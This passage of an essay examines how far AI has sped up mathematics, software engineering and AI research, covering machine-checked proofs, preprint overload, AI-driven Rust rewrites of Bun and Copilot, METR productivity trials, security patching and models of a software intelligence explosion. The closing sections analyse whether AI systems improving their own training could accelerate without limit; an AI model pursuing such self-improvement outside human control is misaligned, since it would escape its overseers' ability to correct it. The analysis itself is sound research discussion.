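A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written version is right, because the two may differ. In September OpenAI announced that its model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one.

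AI can also speed up the checking of ordinary written proofs, though less conclusively. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

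### More papers than people can read

arXiv, the website where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) it called the limit a stopgap response to AI.

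Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so daily submissions rose only about 1%. The limit may have slowed growth, but one month is too little to tell. Because it applies to each person separately, it doesn't limit growth in the number of people submitting.

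STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules more drastically. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Even with these rules, submissions rose from about 800 at the two previous conferences to 1,665. AI can help reviewers find mistakes, but people still have to choose which papers deserve an audience, and a conference has limited time for talks.

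A long publication list has also become a less reliable measure of a researcher. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

These measures ration readers' time, much as observatories ration telescope time, but they don't make anyone read faster. Some are designed to slow authors down.

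### When understanding is the goal

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called this "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They wrote that mathematicians spend a long time discussing and simplifying a breakthrough, ideally until a student can learn it from a textbook. They worried that companies producing true-or-false answers ever faster would damage this process.

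The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* why the problem is new. A proof can be logically valid, which a machine can check, and it can be intelligible, which means people can see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. In the past nobody could write an enormously complicated valid proof without first grasping its main ideas, so valid proofs were usually intelligible too. With AI, a proof can be valid without being intelligible.

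So the slow part of the work may have grown. A mathematician who spent years looking for a proof also learned along the way and could then teach others. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in sequences of differences that helped him years later. If an AI does the searching, people have to do that learning afterwards.

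The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, one person would need more than 14 years to read it. Nobody will read it that way, but Torres reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil its ideas.

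How much AI has sped up mathematics depends on whether one measures the time until a theorem is verified or until mathematicians have absorbed it. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI a theorem would take five years to prove, one year to check and four years for the field to absorb. If AI cuts the proving to three months and the checking to a day, the theorem is verified about 24 times as fast. Absorbing it still takes four years, so the whole process takes four and a quarter years instead of ten, which is about 2.4 times as fast.

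Nearly all the value of a Navier–Stokes proof comes from people understanding it. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their computer models of fluids work. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how they model weather or climate. Mathematicians wanted a solution mainly for the new methods that finding one would require.

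Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis but objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of understanding but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce. If he is right, part of the flood of submissions to arXiv and STOC comes from incentives that universities could change.

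### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen argues that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, so verified machine proofs simply give them more to work with. The classification of finite simple groups supports his argument, since mathematicians have used it for decades even though its proof is too long for any one person to absorb.

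The Riemann hypothesis already has a large stock of uses waiting for it. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis holds, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(x) is a standard estimate of that number. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the formula limits the error in the estimate to less than one part in 10¹⁷. Since November the formula has been a theorem that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and anyone can use it without reading Alpöge's proof.

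Proving the hypothesis changes less in practice than it sounds, because most mathematicians had believed it for decades and were already working out its consequences. The proof removes a small doubt from all of that work. An unexpected answer would have changed more, for instance by showing people they had spent years on a false conjecture.

AI systems can also use theorems that people haven't digested. The Fermat agents constantly built on one another's results, and Prove2Me gave them a plain-language description of each theorem that they could search. Buzzard concluded from their work that AI-written formal proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". People benefit in the same way from the lemmas (small supporting theorems) in Lean's library, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as permanently reusable. A chain of AI-written theorems could therefore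 grow for a long time without waiting for human readers. If the aim is to obtain true statements or prove that software has some property, the gain from faster AI could be close to proportional.

Nguyen's argument is much weaker for teaching students, choosing new questions or applying a method in another field, at least while people do these things, because they need more than a verified proof that nobody can follow.

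AI can help with that work as well. On the day of the Riemann release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. He put the Riemann proof last and a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, first. The Euler proof's three human authors had used AI extensively to write it in a form people can read. A month earlier, experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

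Tao has also proposed a public experiment, described in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), that would use AI to improve people's understanding of a number theory problem instead of just solving it. Better explanations could cut the years a field needs to absorb a proof, perhaps by a lot, but mathematicians would still have to read them and work through the ideas at human speed.

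## Software: faster coding, and the review, repair and release that follow

A change to a program goes through several steps before it helps users, whereas a mathematician can use a theorem as soon as a computer has checked its proof. People decide what the program should do, someone writes the code, automatic tests look for faults, a second programmer reviews the change, the owner releases a new version and users install it. AI has sped up writing the code most. By 2026 agents could also run the tests, fix the failures and look for mistakes in each other's code, but people still made most decisions about what to build, what to accept and when to install it.

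Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of software development work. By Amdahl's law, writing code twice as fast makes the whole job 14–21% faster, and even instant writing would make it only 33–54% faster. These estimates may be about right for an assistant that only writes code, but they are too low for an agent that also does some of the testing and review.

### Two large programs in a new language

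Bun is a free toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It had about 535,000 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate everything into Rust and could improve nothing else in that time, so the team would never have done it by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with an unreleased version of Claude.

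Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files, at a peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked its work for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's own tests and fixed whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Once every test had passed on every kind of computer Bun supports, Sumner tried some commands himself and merged the new code, making it the official version.

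The agents wrote 690 million tokens. One agent writing nonstop at 84 tokens a second would have needed 95 days, so running many copies at once cut the time by almost 90%. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

According to Bun (2026), most users had to wait until 20 August, 98 days after the merge, for version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust. In between, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. One was a placeholder number left in by an agent, which cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The team also added features during those weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Code was already running on the Rust version in June, so the port itself probably didn't need all 98 days.

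Going from a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speedup. If a port written by people had also needed 98 days between merging and release, the total would have been 463 days. The actual total was 109 days, which is about 4.2 times faster.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. One Microsoft engineer, Stephen Toub, directed agents through most of the work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), he estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which implies a roughly four- to sevenfold speedup. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the 800,000 lines took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's own time.

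Toub's team replaced the old code one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate changes. The team released 135 versions during the work, so users were trying the early parts while agents wrote the later ones. Writing the code took about nine times as long as it did for Bun, but both projects went from the first translated file to a finished product in about three and a half months. The projects differ too much for a fair comparison, but it seems that overlapping the steps can save about as much time as writing faster.

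### Why rewrites gain so much

In a rewrite, programmers can answer nearly every question about what the new program should do by running the old one. Bun's tests make more than a million individual checks, and because they are written in a third language, the same tests work on both the Zig and the Rust version. An agent can run them to find out whether it has made a mistake, without asking anyone, much as the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem did with Lean. Chacon's *Grit* describes how agents worked on a rewrite of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, until the new version passed all of Git's own tests.

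Tests don't cover everything, though. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving his own blogging software to a newer system years earlier, without agents. Old web addresses and users' existing passwords still had to work.

Both projects also had an engineer who could accept the result without anyone reading all of it. Sumner read a good deal of the code and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. At GitHub, teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). A hospital buying software for its ventilators would probably want more thorough checking.

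A rewrite can even speed up by more than the engineers do, because the old program keeps changing while they copy it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites used to go. Engineers estimated nine months, but nine months later their colleagues had added about six months of new features to the original, and the rewrite could end up taking more than two years. If each month adds two-thirds of a month of extra work, a nine-month job takes 27 months. If engineers work ten times faster while new features arrive at the old pace, they finish in just under a month, which is 28 times faster. If AI also speeds up the new features tenfold, the rewrite is only ten times faster.

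Agents can write code just as fluently when there is no old program. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directing its Codex agents started from nothing and produced about a million lines in five months. But according to Engineer's Codex, new products are harder to speed up as a whole, because people discover by trial and error how a product should work and whether it should have a given feature. Some of that requires giving users a version and waiting to see what they do with it.

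### Measurements from everyday programming

Most programmers spend their time making small changes to existing products. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The agents of 2026 are far better, so the result is weak evidence about current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates.

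Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error were wide enough to include no gain. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

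*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These speedups are much smaller than Bun's, but the trial had lost many of the tasks where AI helps most.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a researcher building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but doesn't matter much to the project.

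Even the lower figure may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### When changes wait for review

Programmers worldwide build on Microsoft's .NET software platform, so its maintainers examine every change carefully. Microsoft began trying GitHub's coding agent on the platform's core code in May 2025. Over ten months the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up old code (84.7%) and least often at making code run faster (54.5%). It did well on clearly defined jobs but struggled to judge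 how the parts of the system should fit together.

The .NET team found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Nearly two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, which should make review easier. People still have to review the tests, though, because an agent that has misunderstood what the code should do can write a test that requires the wrong behaviour.

A bottleneck of this kind can delay changes as well as limit the gain. Suppose a team writes eight changes a week and can review ten, so each change waits a few days at most. If AI raises the output to 20 changes a week and the reviewers work no faster, the backlog grows by ten a week. After ten weeks, 100 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait ten weeks for review. The team now releases ten changes a week instead of eight, but each one reaches users much later.

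A team in this position can write less, choose more carefully what to review, or review less thoroughly. At OpenAI, the million lines came to about 3,000 per engineer per working day. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would have taken ten hours a day, so the engineers can't have checked every line with much care. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites findings from DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, that link AI adoption to higher delivery throughput and to greater instability, meaning more releases that go wrong and need repair. Less thorough review would produce that pattern, though the link doesn't prove that this is what happened.

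AI reviewers can shorten the review queue, since a company can add more of them when it adds coding agents. In Bun's port, they caught memory errors that the compiler had accepted. They help less with deciding whether the product should have a feature.

### Security repairs depend on other people

Repairs are quickest when the people who find a flaw also own the program. Bun's team runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Claude reproduces each fault and writes a fix for a person to review, and no one outside the team has to approve it. By July 2026 the fuzzer had run Bun's code 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

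Usually the person who finds a flaw is from outside the project, and the flaw is in code that thousands of other programs have copied. Several groups then have to act one after another.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | The project's maintainers, often volunteers | They have to reproduce the problem and weed out false reports |
| Fixing it | The maintainers or the finder | The fix must not break programs that rely on the old behaviour |
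| Releasing the fix | The maintainers, then everyone who distributes a copy | Each of them tests and publishes on their own schedule |
| Installing it | Companies and ordinary users | They may fear disruption, or not know that they have the faulty code |

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem reported on a project that used Claude to examine open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. More work is needed before such fixes reach people's computers. One of the bugs, for example, was a security flaw in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. After libexpat's maintainers publish a fix, operating system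 suppliers have to package it, and projects that include their own copy of libexpat, such as the programming language Python, have to update that copy.

False reports have made the first step slower for some projects. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. In January 2026 he announced that the project would stop paying rewards for reported flaws, because too many people were submitting AI-written reports of problems that didn't exist. Such a report can be written in minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to show that it is wrong. A few months earlier, though, Stenberg had welcomed a researcher's AI-assisted findings, which identified real problems and led to dozens of fixes.

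The last step, installing the new software, can take longest, and AI does little to shorten it. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax still hadn't installed it two months later, when attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people.

Attackers don't need anyone's approval, so they benefit more fully from fast AI. A published fix also shows them where the flaw was, and they can attack computers that haven't installed the fix yet. If AI cuts the time to build an attack from weeks to hours while companies install fixes as slowly as before, those companies are exposed for longer.

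### Proofs that software cannot crash

If AI can prove that a program is free of certain faults, reviewers don't have to search for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this is becoming practical. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic and Theorem started with the existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement and then proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, according to the proofs, no input smaller than 64 megabytes can make any of the 239 test programs crash or misuse memory. Fuzzing can't test that many inputs, since even 100 billion runs are too few to try every five-byte input. The proofs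 run to about 180 million lines, but a computer checks them, so nobody has to read them.

This is good evidence that AI can take over some of the slow steps after coding. It could also help maintainers handle fixes from strangers, because a fix with a machine-checked proof requires less trust in the sender. The maintainer still has to check that the proof establishes the right property.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and someone has to define the right ones. Where a written standard does this, Claude can prove more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude showed the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published specification. No comparable specification exists for how a shopping app should treat its customers.

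The crash proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip. Most phones and laptops have other kinds of chip, so they run different compiled code that would need its own proofs. Claude could probably write those fairly quickly. But it sometimes had to repair a library before it could prove anything about it, and then the proof covers only the repaired version. Users of the old version are no safer until the maintainers accept the repair and the users install it.

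## AI research: whether experiments and training runs hold back faster researchers

An AI company that finds a better way to train its models can start using it without waiting for outside maintainers to accept it or customers to install it. This is one reason most of the recent arguments for a fast takeoff rest on AI research. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't supply the computing power the tests need.

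### The software loop

In the software loop, AI systems do AI research, and the results make the next systems better at it. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, network design, training data and the tools around the finished model. If researchers find a way to run each AI on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which should find the next improvement sooner. A software intelligence explosion would be a version of this loop that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

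Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Later doublings need more papers because researchers find the easy ideas first.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Months | Papers needed if ideas get a little harder | Months |
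|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows down if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. If each needs only one and a half times as many, it takes 75% as long as the one before, and an endless series of doublings takes eight months in total. The dividing line is twice as many papers, which corresponds to a value of 1 for *r*, the returns to research effort.

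Even a loop that slows down can be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to produce about ten trillion tokens a day. Models given up to eight hours for an AI research task wrote about 500,000 tokens each, so those chips could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than existing models. OpenAI would also have to stop using those chips to serve its customers.

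### Twenty million researchers and the same chips

In the toy model, writing a paper takes only a researcher. In practice, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will improve a model, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Faster researchers could plan these tests better, but once the plans were about as good as they could be, the supply of chips would limit how fast research could go. Progress would then slow, because each further improvement takes more experiments to find and the chips can run only so many.

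Experiments already use most of the computing power used for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to the final training of models, while the other 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly produce a released model. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

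AIs that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still be small. But a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep raising it without cutting back on experiments.

### What companies' spending suggests

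If thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily it can, using the spending of four AI companies. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the amount of thinking, by people or AI, and *F* combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. A value of φ below 1 means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a value of λ below 1 means that some effort goes to waste when many researchers work at once. *F* is the formula with a ceiling from the discussion of bottlenecks, written in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ:

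F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much experiments count relative to thinking. Once AI can replace human researchers, *L* grows along with *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether that leads to an explosion depends heavily on σ.

If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress accelerates without limit only if φ alone is above 1. Each discovery would have to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could cause this acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

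To estimate σ, they assumed that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power that gets a given amount of research done. If *w* is a researcher's wage and *p* the price of a unit of computing, it follows that

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much computing per researcher, while one with a σ of zero won't change the mix.

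The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data firm PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company had probably been using. They had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

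They made the estimate in two ways. They first treated *K* as raw computing power, and in the other version they replaced it with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated that number by dividing the company's experiment compute by its training compute, then multiplying by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests.

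| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, with the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate based on raw computing power implies that thinking replaces experiments very easily, so a software intelligence explosion looks possible. With near-frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, meaning that thinking and experiments can't replace each other. (Negative elasticities make no sense in the model, but none of the negative estimates is clearly different from zero.) Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results. That slightly overstates the agreement, because the 0.89 estimate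 is below 1, though its margin of error includes 1. If thinking and experiments count equally, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the original pace, so it would hardly matter at first.

The two versions give different results because they use different prices for the same purchases. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else. But the amount of computing used to train the largest models grew even faster than its price fell. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment a tenth the size of that run costs ten times as much as before. If the price is measured per experiment of this kind, companies spent a larger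 share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This supports using near-frontier experiments as the measure. But that version has weaker data, because assuming a fixed ratio of a third means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If the ratio was constant but wasn't a third, the estimates would be unaffected. If it rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the near-frontier one badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one in 2024, so the ratio isn't clear even for that year, let alone for 2016.

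In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. That seems right. The original study is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for its numbers.

### Whether small experiments are enough

How much a shortage of chips holds back faster researchers depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, more efficient algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They reduce the computing a given experiment needs, but they also make the largest model more capable by the same factor, so an experiment near the new frontier uses as much of the company's computing as one near the old frontier did. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, this would rule out a software-driven explosion.

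Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asked whether researchers could have invented reasoning models, or training on people's ratings, by running any number of tests on a model the size of GPT-2. That 2019 model could barely produce coherent reasoning, so the tests might have shown nothing. Another reader said that many published ideas work on small models and then fail on large ones. This reader, who admitted having no inside knowledge, guessed that companies usually confirm a new training method at no less than a hundredth of full size.

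Algorithms have also improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the first and longest phase of training grew about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the past decade's progress may therefore have depended on more chips every year. It's also possible that researchers concentrated on methods for large models because they knew larger models were coming, and that they would find other methods if the number of chips stopped growing.

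However, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties accurately from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-size experiment. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, they can run more and more useful experiments on the same chips, which keeps raising the ceiling.

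A company could also stop chasing the largest models and aim for one trained with a thousandth of the computing, which would let it run many experiments close to full size. One estimate in the discussion of *Slow corporations* is that this would set the company back by a little over four years of normal progress in algorithms. If research then went ten times faster, the company would make up that progress in about five months. The plan fails if small models can't become good enough at research, however clever their training is, and nobody has tested whether they can.

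### Replies to a sixfold ceiling

Epoch AI had quantified the objection about computing power using an elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, calculated that with this elasticity, and if thinking and experiments count equally, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. He gave several reasons to think the true limit is higher.

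He doubts that an estimate from manufacturing applies to AI research. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a test at a thousandth of full size, and it can't gain nearly as much by optimising every step. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of six, but that figure could be too high or too low. If AI research depends on testing even more than manufacturing depends on machines, its ceiling would be lower.

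Such estimates also leave out the gains from smarter or faster workers. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. If they are right, excellent human staff alone would reach the sixfold limit, leaving no room for gains from millions of copies or superhuman ability, which makes six look too low. But this is a guess by eight people, and it concerns talent rather than speed. A researcher who thinks ten times faster with the same judgement may only choose the same experiments sooner.

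Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment. They could catch bugs before starting, pick more informative tests, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and study old results more closely. In the formula, the ceiling is proportional to the value of the experiments, so if researchers learn twice as much from each one, the ceiling rises from six to twelve. To reach 60, they would have to learn ten times as much from each. The possible gain depends on how much companies waste now. Another reader of *Slow corporations* suspected that thinking longer about an experiment stops helping quite quickly, and noted that researchers mostly learn good judgement by running experiments.

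Davidson gives an extreme toy example of why no limit is absolute: enough AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. This would take far more computing power than the experiment, since the researchers themselves run on chips.

Davidson's strongest reply is that each experiment needs less compute as algorithms become more efficient. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so experiments increase along with thinking. Under the assumptions behind the sixfold ceiling, a hundredfold increase in thinking makes progress 3.9 times as fast if the number of experiments stays the same, and about 24 times as fast if each experiment also needs only a tenth of the compute. The second figure is well above the ceiling, but it applies only if researchers can learn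 what they need from models of a given ability. If they need experiments near the frontier, the number of experiments stays fixed and the sixfold ceiling still holds.

Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it isn't conclusive. A leading company could have kept its own number of experiments steady by owning a growing share of the world's chips. The number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have hidden part of the effect.

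He also argues that AI can improve by several routes and needs only one that avoids the shortage. Better prompts, better tools around a model and short rounds of extra training all take much less computing than a new model. It is unclear how long such a route would keep producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts that each use half of the computing. If AI researchers make one part infinitely efficient but can't improve the other, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

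Finally, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible in itself and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is an informed judgement, but the ceiling is what is in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low one.

His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and zero, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He says the exact value in this range makes little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates the difference, because at a thousandfold the formula already gives progress 10 times as fast for a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast for a ρ of zero, though either would be a dramatic change. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the shortage of computing at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more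 training compute, achieved in less than a year without new hardware.

### Three months for each new model

Training a model takes time as well as chips, sometimes three months or more. If every improvement required training a new model from scratch, a company could complete only about four generations a year, however fast its researchers thought. Each generation might improve more than the last, but the researchers would have to use the old model until the new one was ready.

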